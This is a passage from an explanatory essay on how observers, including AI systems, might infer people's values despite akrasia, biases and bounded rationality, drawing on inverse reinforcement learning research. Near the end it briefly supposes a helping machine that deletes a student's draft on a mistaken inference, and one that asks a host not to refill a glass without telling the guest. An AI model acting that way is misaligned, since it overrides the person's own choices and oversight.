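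These were small pilot studies, and most of the other agents were programs that planned as the method assumed. The observer also had a list of three to 20 possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes the fixed list by letting the agent's moves suggest goals. If someone puts an "i" on top of an "n", for example, the observer might consider "pink". *More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents with limited memory, which earlier work had mostly neglected.

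Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hoped that such methods would stop machines from treating people's failures as evidence that they never wanted to succeed. They mention gaps between goals and intentions, and between intentions and actions. But the agent in their model always follows its current plan. It can plan badly, but it can't knowingly act against a good plan it has made, as Anna did with her drink.

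### Inferring what a driver ignores

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer what people fail to notice. In their simplest task, a driver crosses a grid towards a goal worth 100 points. The driver loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the drive. On ice, the driver's car has a 40% chance of sliding to one side.

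The driver in their model first chooses which objects to notice, losing one point for each, and then drives as well as possible as if no other objects were there. It is also biased towards noticing or ignoring particular kinds of object, perhaps from learning on other roads. For example, someone who has only driven in southern California may ignore ice.

Suppose one patch of ice lies between two cones and another between two parked cars. A driver who slides on the first patch loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average. A driver who slides on the second loses 0.4 × 200 = 80, because a crash also means losing the 100 points for reaching the goal. A bias of 10 points against noticing ice will usually outweigh the first danger but not the second, whereas a bias of 100 will usually outweigh both. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with two simulated drivers. The one with a moderate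 bias drives over only the first of two ice patches, while the one with a strong bias drives over both.

They then simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 drives. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that a driver will usually notice parked cars even with a bias against noticing them, which makes the bias hard to detect.

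Standard inverse reinforcement learning did badly with a driver who tended to ignore ice. The researchers supplied the true scores but let the method fit an added reward for driving on ice, as well as how random and impatient the driver was. The best fit was a noisier driver that sometimes missed the goal. The original driver had crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. No combination of rewards, noise and impatience that the method considered could reproduce the behaviour of someone who hadn't noticed the ice.

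Finally, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers using ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Each simulated driver noticed only one other vehicle at a time, and about 12 minutes of its driving was enough to recover three biases that affected which vehicle it noticed.

The researchers simulated all these drivers with the same model they then used to draw inferences from the driving, so the results don't yet show that the method works on people. They also knew what the drivers wanted, whereas an observer of Anna doesn't know what she wants. Banerjee and colleagues leave it to future work to infer what drivers want as part of the same inference and to test the method on real human behaviour.

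### If costs can be anything

Davidson warned that explaining an irrational act too well turns it into concealed rationality. Resource-rational explanations can do this with a single term, the penalty for the time and attention a decision takes. Suppose that results are worth between −1 and 1 to Anna, and that she decides in some way *d*, however foolish. Suppose also that the penalty is 0 for *d* and 3 for every other way of deciding. Then V(*d*) is at least −1, and the value of any alternative is at most 1 − 3 = −2. So *d* is her best option, whatever she values.

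If an observer can assume any limits on a person's time and attention, he can therefore fit any values to any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann reach the same conclusion in their first theorem, using a planner that ignores the rewards.

Less extreme costs cause trouble too. Here are two explanations of Anna's second drink:

| | Value of accepting | Value of declining | Effort of declining | Accepting is better by |
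|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values stopping more | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| She values the drink more | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Accepting is better by 1 in both rows, so the Boltzmann formula predicts that she will accept equally often in each. But she wants to stop in the first row and wants the drink in the second.

Icard calls this risk of triviality the most formidable challenge to explanations based on optimality. The usual method can increase this risk. Lieder and Griffiths recommend that researchers specify a problem and the costs of solving it, work out the best solution, and compare it with what people do. If the two differ, researchers may revise the costs and try again. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) also notes that the approach leaves researchers considerable freedom in choosing costs and mental mechanisms.

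### Measuring costs separately

Supporters of resource rationality can reply that costs needn't be free. Icard points out that researchers often measure an amount of some resource, such as the number of steps in a calculation, and multiply it by a single price. If *T* is the amount and *k* is the price, then:

$$V(d) = U(d) - k\,T(d)$$

The same *k* applies to every way of deciding that the researchers compare, so they can't penalise the sensible ones more than the foolish one unless the sensible ones use more of the resource.

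They can also test whether effort explains a choice by changing how much effort it takes. If a phone finds the faster route instantly, Anna should take it if she cares only about time, but not if she loves the view. Similarly, someone could make it easier to refuse the host, perhaps by letting guests turn their glasses over. If Anna then stopped at one drink, that would support the first row of the table, but it would leave open whether she had been avoiding mental effort or an awkward moment with her host, which she might care about in its own right.

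Some of the theory's predictions have survived tests of this kind. Icard describes research by Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman on how people simplify their decisions, for example by walking round a familiar supermarket without thinking about each turn. Their model predicts that people will respond faster when they run through a familiar sequence, and will simplify more when they have other things to think about. Experiments found both effects. Rewards, time pressure and mental load also affect how far an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, as we would expect if adjusting an estimate takes effort.

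Eye movements could provide another check. Banerjee and colleagues cite research that models drivers' attention using gaze data and reaction times. If a driver's behaviour suggests she ignores ice, an eye tracker can show whether she looks at it. This evidence would be imperfect, because people can look at something without taking it in.

The theory can also fail. When people earn points for correctly judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they gather more evidence than they should if they want to earn points as fast as possible. Lieder and Griffiths allow researchers to stop revising their model after reasonable attempts to describe people's limits accurately, even if people still do worse than the model predicts. Any remaining shortfall may then be a real mistake.

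These are good replies to the charge that resource rationality is empty, but they help less in working out what someone values. A clock can measure how long Anna would spend looking for a route, but not how much she would mind. She may skip the search because she hates maps or because she doesn't care about arriving two minutes earlier. In experiments, researchers can pay people for good results, which gives them a fair idea of what their subjects want. They can then use the subjects' choices to estimate how much the subjects mind thinking. Nobody has set the value of Anna's evening in this way. An observer could estimate how much she minds thinking on car journeys and apply that estimate at dinner, but he would have to assume that she minds it equally in both situations.

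### Good for whom?

A bias may also be a good solution to a problem that people no longer face. Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether researchers could work out how people plan by treating many biases as optimal in our ancestors' environments. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice. The approach also assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case".

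Suppose that in the past, people who accepted rich food and drink whenever somebody offered it had more surviving children. That might explain why Anna finds the second glass hard to refuse. It wouldn't show that she values drinking it, because she may not care how many descendants she has. In Icard's formula, U can stand for evolutionary fitness, pleasure, a person's own preferences or a score chosen by an experimenter, and the best available act by one of these measures can be bad by another.

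The objection has less force when learning has shaped the habit. If Anna stopped looking for shortcuts because looking had rarely been worth it to her, the habit reflects her own goals. But people also learn habits that serve them badly, so an observer would need to know what rewarded Anna's.

### Limited or akratic?

Anna does what she thinks best when she drives the longer way. She doesn't know about the shorter one, so she never judges that she should take it. If a friend later shows it to her, she may be sorry to have missed it, but she can say that it wasn't worth looking for.

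At dinner, by contrast, she has already compared one drink with two and judged that she should stop at one, so the effort of thinking can't explain why she accepts the second. The two cases fit a distinction Icard mentions between not trying to find the best option, which can be sensible, and choosing a worse option when a strictly better one is "conspicuously available".

Acting on her judgement may still take effort, and Lieder and Griffiths include the effort of overriding an automatic response among the drawbacks that affect decisions. If Anna decides that refusing isn't worth this effort, her accepting isn't akratic, as Watson noted. But if she takes the effort into account, still judges it better to refuse and then accepts, she breaks her own standard. A theorist might explain her lapse by finding that her mind as a whole uses its resources efficiently, perhaps because the habit of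 accepting what hosts offer saves her trouble at most dinners, but this wouldn't justify the lapse.

So an act can be both resource-rational and akratic. Limited people can also fall short of their own standards without noticing, as when Anna forgets her early start. To find out which kind of failure an act involves, an observer has to know what the person had in mind when she acted. Several kinds of evidence bear on this:

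| Evidence | If Anna lacked time or attention | If she was akratic |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reminds her of her early start as the host pours | She may well refuse | She already had it in mind, and may still accept |
| Someone asks her then what would be best | She needs to think, or says that accepting would be | She says that refusing would be |
| She has longer to decide | She may reach a different verdict | Her verdict stays the same, whatever she does |
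| She looks back the next day | She regrets something she overlooked | She regrets something she knew at the time |

Response times are less useful here. Anna might accept quickly because she didn't think or because she had finished thinking, and she might hesitate because she was undecided or because she was struggling to follow her verdict. Higher stakes don't separate the cases well either. If her employer walked in, she might refuse because she started paying attention or because she found it easier to control herself.

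The reminder is probably the best test, especially when combined with the question. If Anna says "Oh, of course" and puts her glass down, she had probably lost track of her early start. If she says "I know, I really should stop" and holds out her glass, lack of information is a poor explanation. The observer would still have to rule out other things that can look like akrasia, such as a change of mind or a compulsion. A reminder can also change what it is meant to test, because it might prompt Anna to reconsider.

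## How far do models of human error improve the inference of values?

An observer who knows that Anna wasn't short of time or attention can rule out only one kind of mistake. To learn her values from many dinners, he also needs a model of the mistakes she does make. The simplest is the Boltzmann formula, which treats mistakes as random.

### Errors that don't cancel out

Random errors do little to stop an observer from inferring someone's values. Suppose stopping at one drink is worth 1 unit more to Anna than having a second, and she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Over 100 dinners, she will accept a second drink about 27 times. To estimate how much more she values accepting than stopping, the observer can take the logarithm of the odds that she accepts and divide by β. This gives ln(27/73), or about −1, which is correct. Watching more dinners would make the estimate more precise.

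Now suppose that Anna's lapses are systematic. She accepts whenever a host brings the bottle round, which happens at 90 of the 100 dinners. The same calculation gives ln(90/10), or about 2.2, so the observer concludes that she values the second drink considerably more than stopping. Observing more dinners only makes him more confident. He also has to count as mistakes the ten dinners at which she did what she thought best.

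He can't fix this by assuming that Anna is less reliable. If he lowers β to 0.5, he has to divide by 0.5, which doubles the estimate to 4.4 in favour of the drink. For any β above zero, the model assigns the higher value to whichever of two acts she chooses more than half the time.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still get their values wrong. The paper proposes building particular human errors, including a changing attitude to delay, into the model of the person. Much of the later research on this problem starts from this paper.

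### Preferences that reverse as a reward gets close

People usually care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it. In *hyperbolic discounting*, the present value of a reward *r* after a delay *d* is:

$$\text{value} = \frac{r}{1 + kd}$$

The number *k* measures how steeply the person discounts. Take *k* = 1, and suppose that someone can have either a reward of 5 or a reward of 9 that comes one step later:

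| Steps until the smaller reward | Value of the 5 | Value of the 9 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.80 | The 9 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.25 | The 9 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | The 9 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.50 | The 5 |

The preference reverses because the first step of waiting reduces a reward's value by a much larger proportion than later steps do. Waiting one step instead of none halves the value, but waiting four steps instead of three reduces it by only a fifth. Similarly, people may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

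Standard models in reinforcement learning discount *exponentially*: every step of waiting multiplies the value by the same factor. If that factor is 0.5, a reward of 5 now is worth more than a reward of 9 one step later (5 to 4.5), and it is still worth more when both are three steps further away (0.63 to 0.56). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that only exponential discounting never produces reversals, and that much behavioural research finds that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

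A formula for discounting doesn't say how people plan when their preferences are going to change. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym. Say that Anna can buy a membership, which costs her 1. She can then exercise, which costs her 16, and one step later she enjoys benefits worth 30. She can also go home at either point, which is worth 0. With *k* = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before she buys, so it beats going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. What she does depends on the kind of planner she is:

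- **Naive.** She buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home.
- **Sophisticated.** She foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't buy the membership.
- **Resolute.** She buys the membership and exercises, because she sticks to the preferences she started with.

### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues tested naive and sophisticated planners on a small map with several places to eat. Alice, a naive planner, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but turns off just before reaching it and eats at a doughnut shop. If she wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to a branch closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Beth, a sophisticated planner, has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

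Both can happen with the numbers from the table. In this example there is no closer branch, the doughnuts are worth 5 and the café is worth 9. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is one step beyond it. Alice sets off for the café because at the start it is worth 1.80 to her and the doughnuts 1.25. She gives in at the shop door, where the doughnuts are worth 5 to her and the café 4.5. Beth knows that on this route she would end up with doughnuts, which are worth 1.25 to her at the start. She takes a six-step detour to the café instead, because that is worth 9/7, or about 1.29.

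An observer can infer Alice's values from these walks. If *k* is 1 and the doughnuts are worth 5, she would set off for the café only if it was worth more than 6.25, and would give in at the door only if the café was worth less than 10. If she sets off and then gives in, the observer can conclude that she values the café more than the doughnuts, by between 1.25 and 5.

The observer in the paper doesn't know this much in advance. It considers many possible walkers, who differ in how much they value each place, which places they believe are open, how steeply they discount, how random their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or don't discount at all. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations best explain the walk. Several very different combinations may explain it well. For example, Beth may have taken the longer route because she was heading for a noodle shop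 that she didn't know was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements in three experiments:

1. They showed 120 people Alice's or Beth's walk, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The explanations that people rated highest were giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.
2. They showed one of the walks to 71 other people without any background, and asked them to explain it in their own words. These people more often mentioned false beliefs or a preference for a particular branch. The model agreed with them about the three likeliest explanations of each walk.
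3. They showed 50 people three trips by one walker, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A model without changing preferences inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts, and treated the café trip as noise.

The 54% in the third result had a margin of error of seven points, so people may have been evenly split. But even a 50–50 split would count against the idea that people simply infer that someone values most what they choose most often.

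The experiments show that the model's inferences about what a walker values are much like people's, but they can't show that either set of inferences is right. Evans and colleagues wanted future research to find a standard other than human judgement.

### Is a discounter akratic?

Giving in to temptation doesn't by itself make Alice akratic. At the door of the shop, the doughnuts are worth 5 to her and the café 4.5, so she does what she most prefers at that moment. Both of Davidson's principles about wanting and judging can be true of her, since the model doesn't imply that she would say at the door that the café was better. Her preferences changed on the way, so she is inconsistent over time, whereas Anna is inconsistent at a single moment.

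The model fits some related cases better. One is the drinker whose judgement changes along with his preference as he walks into the bar. Another is going back on a resolution, which Holton calls weakness of will. A naive planner who buys a gym membership and then goes home instead of exercising has gone back on a resolution, whether or not she has changed her mind about what is best.

A defender of the model could reply that it contains two rankings of Alice's options at the same moment. Without discounting, the café is worth 9 and the doughnuts 5. With discounting, the café is worth 4.5 and the doughnuts are still worth 5. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as her preferences. If the undiscounted values measure how highly she ranks each option, and the discounted values measure how strongly each option moves her, the model becomes something like Mele's account of akrasia.

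This interpretation of the numbers is possible, but Alice's walk is no evidence for it. The undiscounted values affect her actions only through the discounted ones, so she would take the same route whether or not she judged at the door that the café was better. To represent Anna, a researcher would have to add a judgement that persists while she acts and has effects of its own, which might include making her hesitate or say "I really should stop". The observer would then need to look for these effects as well as her choices.

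Hyperbolic discounting also covers only one kind of lapse, in which people are too attracted to immediate rewards. Davidson's example of a man who gets out of bed to brush his teeth is the opposite, since the man gives up immediate comfort for something he thinks isn't worth it.

A further question is why the undiscounted values should count as the person's real preferences. In an interview for Davey's *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018), Evans imagines someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. He asks whether this is a bias or shows that the person values living for the moment. According to Davey, Evans thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible in general, to tell which actions come from people's values and which from their biases.

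### What mistakes can reveal

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) argues that an observer who knows how a person errs can often learn that person's values more easily than those of a perfectly rational person.

One study simulated people with different biases by altering the standard equation for planning ahead. Some, for example, were short-sighted, some were too optimistic, and some overestimated their control over chance events. Each acted in 20 small, randomly generated environments, and an observer who knew the type and strength of the bias tried to work out which of 64 reward functions the person had. After seeing 30 steps of behaviour, the observer learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias except a distorted response to gains and losses.

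In a driving simulation, each driver was behind a slower car and had one of four reward functions, which put different weights on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function, so an observer learned almost nothing about it from their behaviour. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged, unless they cared a great deal about speed, in which case they overtook by going off the road. The observer gained about as much information from a short-sighted driver as from the answer to a yes-or-no question.

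Alice is a similar case. If she had planned without discounting and walked straight to the café, the observer would have learned only that the café was worth more to her than the doughnuts. Because she set off for the café and then gave in to the doughnuts, the observer also learned that the café was worth less than 10 to her.

Random errors can also indicate how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A perfectly rational Anna would always decline a second drink, whether declining was better by 1 or by 3. An Anna who chose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would accept 27% of the time if the difference were 1 and about 5% if it were 3. Chan and colleagues prove that in some situations an observer can learn nothing about a person's reward function from perfectly rational behaviour, but can identify it completely from Boltzmann behaviour.

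Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a related result in May 2026 for people who are still learning what they like. If an observer assumes only that such a person's mistakes become negligible on average, he can learn her favourite option by always predicting that it is her latest choice. But in general he can't learn anything about her other preferences. The proof uses the case of someone who picks the same option every time. If Anna watches a thriller every night, she may like nothing else, or she may like every kind of film equally.

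The observer can learn more if Anna settles into choosing by the Boltzmann formula, because she still sometimes chooses worse options. If she ends up watching thrillers on 70% of nights, comedies on 20% and horror films on 10%, an observer who assumes β = 1 can infer that she values thrillers above comedies by ln(70/20), or 1.25, and comedies above horror films by 0.69. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of such estimates shrinks as the observer watches for longer, if the person learns quickly enough. The guarantee is weaker when the person chooses some options very rarely.

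These results are encouraging, but they all depend on the observer knowing how the person errs. Chan and colleagues worked with simulated people partly because nobody can check an inference against a real person's reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the Boltzmann formula is not a realistic model of limited minds, since a person would have to know the exact value of every option to follow it perfectly.

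### What the right model leaves open

Suppose an observer knows exactly how Anna errs. She is a naive planner who discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1, and she otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. He also knows how often she takes each option at the gym. Skalse and Abate prove that he may still be unable to work out what would be best for her.

Here are two reward functions that Anna might have. The first is from their gym example, and the second is a rival that fits the same behaviour:

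| | She wants to be fit | She just likes joining things |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | 0 |
| What follows exercise | 30 | −2 |
| **Value of buying, before she buys** | 1 | 1 |
| **Value of exercising, once she has bought** | −1 | −1 |

Going home is worth 0 in both columns. At each choice, her options have the same discounted values in both columns, so both predict that she buys a membership 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time. More observations at this gym could not show which column is right.

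But they differ on which plan would be best for her if she didn't discount. In the first column, the best plan is to buy a membership and exercise, which is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13. In the second, that plan is worth −1, and the best plan is to buy a membership and go home. A machine designed to correct for her impatience couldn't determine whether to encourage her to exercise.

When a person discounts exponentially and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, more than one reward function still fits her behaviour, but the same plan is best under all of them in that environment if the observer plans with her discount factor. Skalse and Abate show that, in almost any environment, these reward functions no longer all have the same best plan when the observer discounts the first step differently from her. Someone who treats impatience as an error infers her reward function in order to plan with a different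 discount, so this result applies to them.

Their theorems concern a single environment, so watching Anna in another may help. If the results of exercise came after two steps instead of one, exercising would be worth −16 + 30/3 = −6 in the first column and about −0.67 in the second. She would then hardly ever exercise in the first case and would exercise about a third of the time in the second. This comparison works only if she plans and discounts the same way at both gyms.

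### The cost of a wrong model

An observer usually doesn't know how a person errs. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still finishes late. The student most likely underestimated how long the work would take, as people often do. An observer who instead attributed the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

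In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer that wrongly assumed a biased person chose by the Boltzmann formula sometimes reached worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An observer that assumes random errors infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

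They also found that an imperfect model of human error can still help. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Knowing that a person was short-sighted also helped, even if the observer was wrong about whether that person stopped planning after a few steps or discounted the future too steeply.

In the first theorem of *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that improving a model need not improve the inference. When the possible acts form a continuous range, they can construct, for any set of observed acts, a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the observer's model in every situation, but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. They do this by changing the person's probabilities only at the observed acts.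 For example, she might be far more likely to choose an act within a tiny interval if she has one particular reward function. If the interval is narrow enough, her behaviour as a whole hardly changes, but the observer has seen an act from inside it and draws the wrong conclusion.

Real people are unlikely to err at exactly the points that an observer has sampled. Hong and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that limits the damage under a smoothness condition called *strong log-concavity*:

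$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here θ* is the set of numbers that describe the person's true reward function, and θ̃ is the observer's estimate of them. *D* measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the person's own, averaged over the situations she gets into, and *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving *D* halves the upper bound on the expected squared error.

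The condition implies, roughly, that as something becomes more valuable to a person, she can't start choosing an act more often again once she has begun to choose it less often. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But the condition can fail for people who plan around their own temptations, as Beth does. If the café is worth less than 8.75 to her, she walks straight to the doughnut shop. If it is worth between 8.75 and 10, she takes the detour. If it is worth more than 10, she takes the direct route again, because she knows that she can walk past the shop without giving in. Hong and colleagues also give a counterexample, and they warn that an observer who relies on the theorem where the condition fails could make disastrous inferences without knowing it.

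In their experiments, smaller errors in the model of the person did go with smaller errors in the inferred reward. Most of the experiments used simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how their environment worked or were still learning. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The observer had to infer where the pad was, using a model that mixed near-perfect play with a copy of how these people played. The more the model resembled the people, the better the observer located the pad.

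This test is favourable because the observer had to learn only one number, and each new model was directly adjusted to be closer to the players' actual behaviour. A researcher trying to improve a model of Anna has no complete record of her behaviour to adjust it to. The researcher could record what Anna does at dinner, but the model also has to predict what Anna would do if she had different values.

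### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

If choosing the wrong bias is so costly, it might be better to let a machine learn each person's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this. Since Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't separate a person's planner from her rewards, they had to add assumptions. One was that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They combined this with either of two others:

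- The observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and can use these to learn how she errs.
- The person is close to optimal, so the observer can start from a nearly perfect planner and adjust it.

All of these are normative assumptions, though fairly modest ones. The first is still strong, as Shah and colleagues admit, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

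They used a neural network to represent the planner. It took a map and a set of rewards as inputs, and produced a policy. The people were simulations that moved around small grids, and they included optimal agents, naive and sophisticated discounters, short-sighted agents, and agents who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a version whose choices were noisy. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards:

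| How the observer modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal behaviour | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann behaviour | 80% |
| Learned the biases, knowing the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| Learned the biases, starting from a nearly perfect planner | 86% |
| Learned the biases with no such start | 3% |

Learning the biases therefore helped, but only with an extra assumption. The last row shows what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem can mean in practice. The method with no special start was nearly useless for finding out what the agents wanted, but it was the best at predicting what they would do when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same. It predicted 72% of the optimal agents' moves, compared with 64% for the same method with a nearly perfect start.

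The neural network also introduced errors of its own, because it could only approximate good planning. When the person was optimal, an exact planner scored 98%, while the two successful learning methods scored about 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases, at least until such networks improved. But the exact planner did well only when its model of the person was good, and it scored just 9% with a person who chose by the Boltzmann formula. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between pure learning and fixed assumptions, in which machines start from what psychologists know about human biases but can still adapt to the individual.

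### Trusting some choices less than others

In May 2026, Horter and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for training language models on human preferences. They keep the Boltzmann formula but use a lower β for choices that look biased. The method needs less detail than a full model of the person because it doesn't have to describe how a bias works.

One bias they consider appears in a well-known experiment. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares deeply about social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

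For each comparison between two answers, a second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability *D* that the person's choice reflects a bias. The method then sets β to:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m(\theta - D))}$$

In this formula, θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and *m* determines how sharply it falls. With *m* = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a *D* of 0.2 gets a β of about 0.95, and one with a *D* of 0.8 gets about 0.05. Suppose three people choose the biased answer about Linda, each with a *D* of 0.8, and one person chooses the correct answer, with a *D* of 0.2. If training starts from equal scores for the two answers, each choice shifts the scores toward the chosen answer in proportion to its β. The three biased choices have a combined weight of about 0.14 and the correct one has a weight of about 0.95, so the correct answer ends up with the higher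 score.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. They simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with a fixed β answered only about 1.7% of the test questions correctly. The model trained with a varying β answered 67.6% correctly, up from 42.4% before this training.

The gain depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The method also relied on 20 labelled examples of each bias, which Horter and colleagues used to reverse the judge's verdicts where they were systematically wrong. Because the study used simulated biased preferences, its results don't yet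 show how well the method would work with real people's choices.

The questions also had answers that the researchers could treat as correct. Probability theory shows that most people are wrong about Linda, but it doesn't show whether Anna is wrong to have a second drink. Horter and colleagues recognise that reinterpreting people's stated preferences may be paternalistic, but reply that they do so only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable when a bias leads people to a false answer, but less convincing for a choice like Anna's. Research can show that people often accept drinks they had meant to refuse without showing whether they value drinking or refusing more.

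The conclusion drawn from Anna's 100 dinners depends heavily on the judge. With a fixed β, the observer concludes that she values the second drink more than stopping, because she took it at 90 dinners and stopped at ten. If a judge puts the probability of bias at 0.8 for each drink and 0.2 for each refusal, the 90 drinks count for about 4.3 and the ten refusals for about 9.5. The observer then concludes from the same behaviour that she values stopping more.

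## When judgement and action conflict, which shows what a person values?

Suppose the observer knows exactly what Anna was thinking at one of her 100 dinners. She had judged that she should stop at one drink, still thought so as she held out her glass for a second, and could have refused. He still has to decide whether she values the second drink more than stopping.

The answer matters to anyone who wants to help her, such as a machine that could ask next week's host not to refill her glass. The machine could base its decision on what she chose, what she judged best, whichever of the two fits better with the other things she cares about, or what she had resolved to do beforehand.

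### Going by what she chose

Economists who rely on *revealed preference* infer what people prefer from what they choose. Anna could have declined the second drink but took it, so on this view she preferred it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this approach is appealing because it promises to derive a person's preferences directly from her choices and to put a number on how strong they are.

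There is a good case for judging Anna's values by her choices. She gave up a clear head the next morning for the wine, but gave up nothing by saying "I really should stop." A machine that goes by her choices is also less likely to replace her values with its own. Hare thought that the surest way to learn someone's moral principles was to study what he did. Davidson, in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), treats preferring one thing to another as more basic than wanting something, partly because preference has a "sturdy connection" with choice.

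It is difficult to infer Anna's values from her choices because the choices conflict. She takes a second drink when the host brings the bottle round but stops at one when he leaves it on the sideboard. If he had emailed her that morning to ask how many glasses she wanted, she would have said one, and that answer would also have been a choice.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a rule for people whose choices vary like this. Roughly, *x* ranks above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Anna sometimes has two drinks when she could stop at one, and sometimes stops at one when she could have two, so the rule ranks neither above the other. If she never has five, it ranks both above five.

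The rule also avoids a circular ranking in the case of Davidson's renter, whose preferences are circular. He never takes the medium house when the large one is available, or the small one when the medium one is, so large ranks above medium and medium above small. He prefers the small house to the large one when those are the only two on offer, but small doesn't rank above large, because he takes the large house when all three are available.

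The same reasoning rules out circular rankings in general, as long as the person always chooses something. Suppose *x* ranked above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *x*. If someone offered her all three, she could not choose any of them, because each would rank below another available option.

Bernheim and Rangel call their rule the most discerning measure of welfare that never overrules choice. Bernheim (2008) adds in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that the rule avoids assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. But it often gives no answer. If Anna stopped at one drink at 999 dinners and had two at the next, the rule would no longer rank one drink above two.

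Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, and an obvious one is to leave out choices that were errors. If Anna once took a drink because the bottle was mislabelled, few people would object to leaving out that choice. Leaving out the drinks she took against her judgement is more controversial, because she knew what she was doing. If the observer leaves them out, and she never otherwise has a second drink, one drink ranks above two. If he leaves out her refusals instead, perhaps because he thinks she was nervous in front of colleagues, two drinks can rank above one. The ranking then depends on a normative assumption about which choices count, which the observer can't derive from Anna's choices.

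### Going by what she judged

The case for going by Anna's judgement is that in making it she had already weighed the taste of the wine and her host's feelings. If the observer treats her taking the drink as further evidence of how much the wine matters to her, he counts her liking for it twice.

A defender of revealed preference could reply that Anna gave the wine too little weight when she judged, and that her action shows how much it really matters to her. That is possible, but she may instead have wanted the wine more than she thought it was worth because it was close, as Mele's account allows. Suppose Anna never pours a second glass of the same wine when the bottle is across the room. It would taste just as good, so having the bottle in front of her seems to change her behaviour. Crossing the room takes some effort, but probably not enough to explain the difference if the wine mattered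 to her more than her morning.

Going by Anna's judgement also respects her in a way that revealed preference doesn't. She decided that her morning mattered more, and anyone who says she must really have wanted the drink is contradicting her about her own priorities.

Even so, it doesn't follow that the machine should message the host. Anna may value both stopping at one drink and making that decision herself, and she might reasonably be angry to learn that the machine had made arrangements without telling her.

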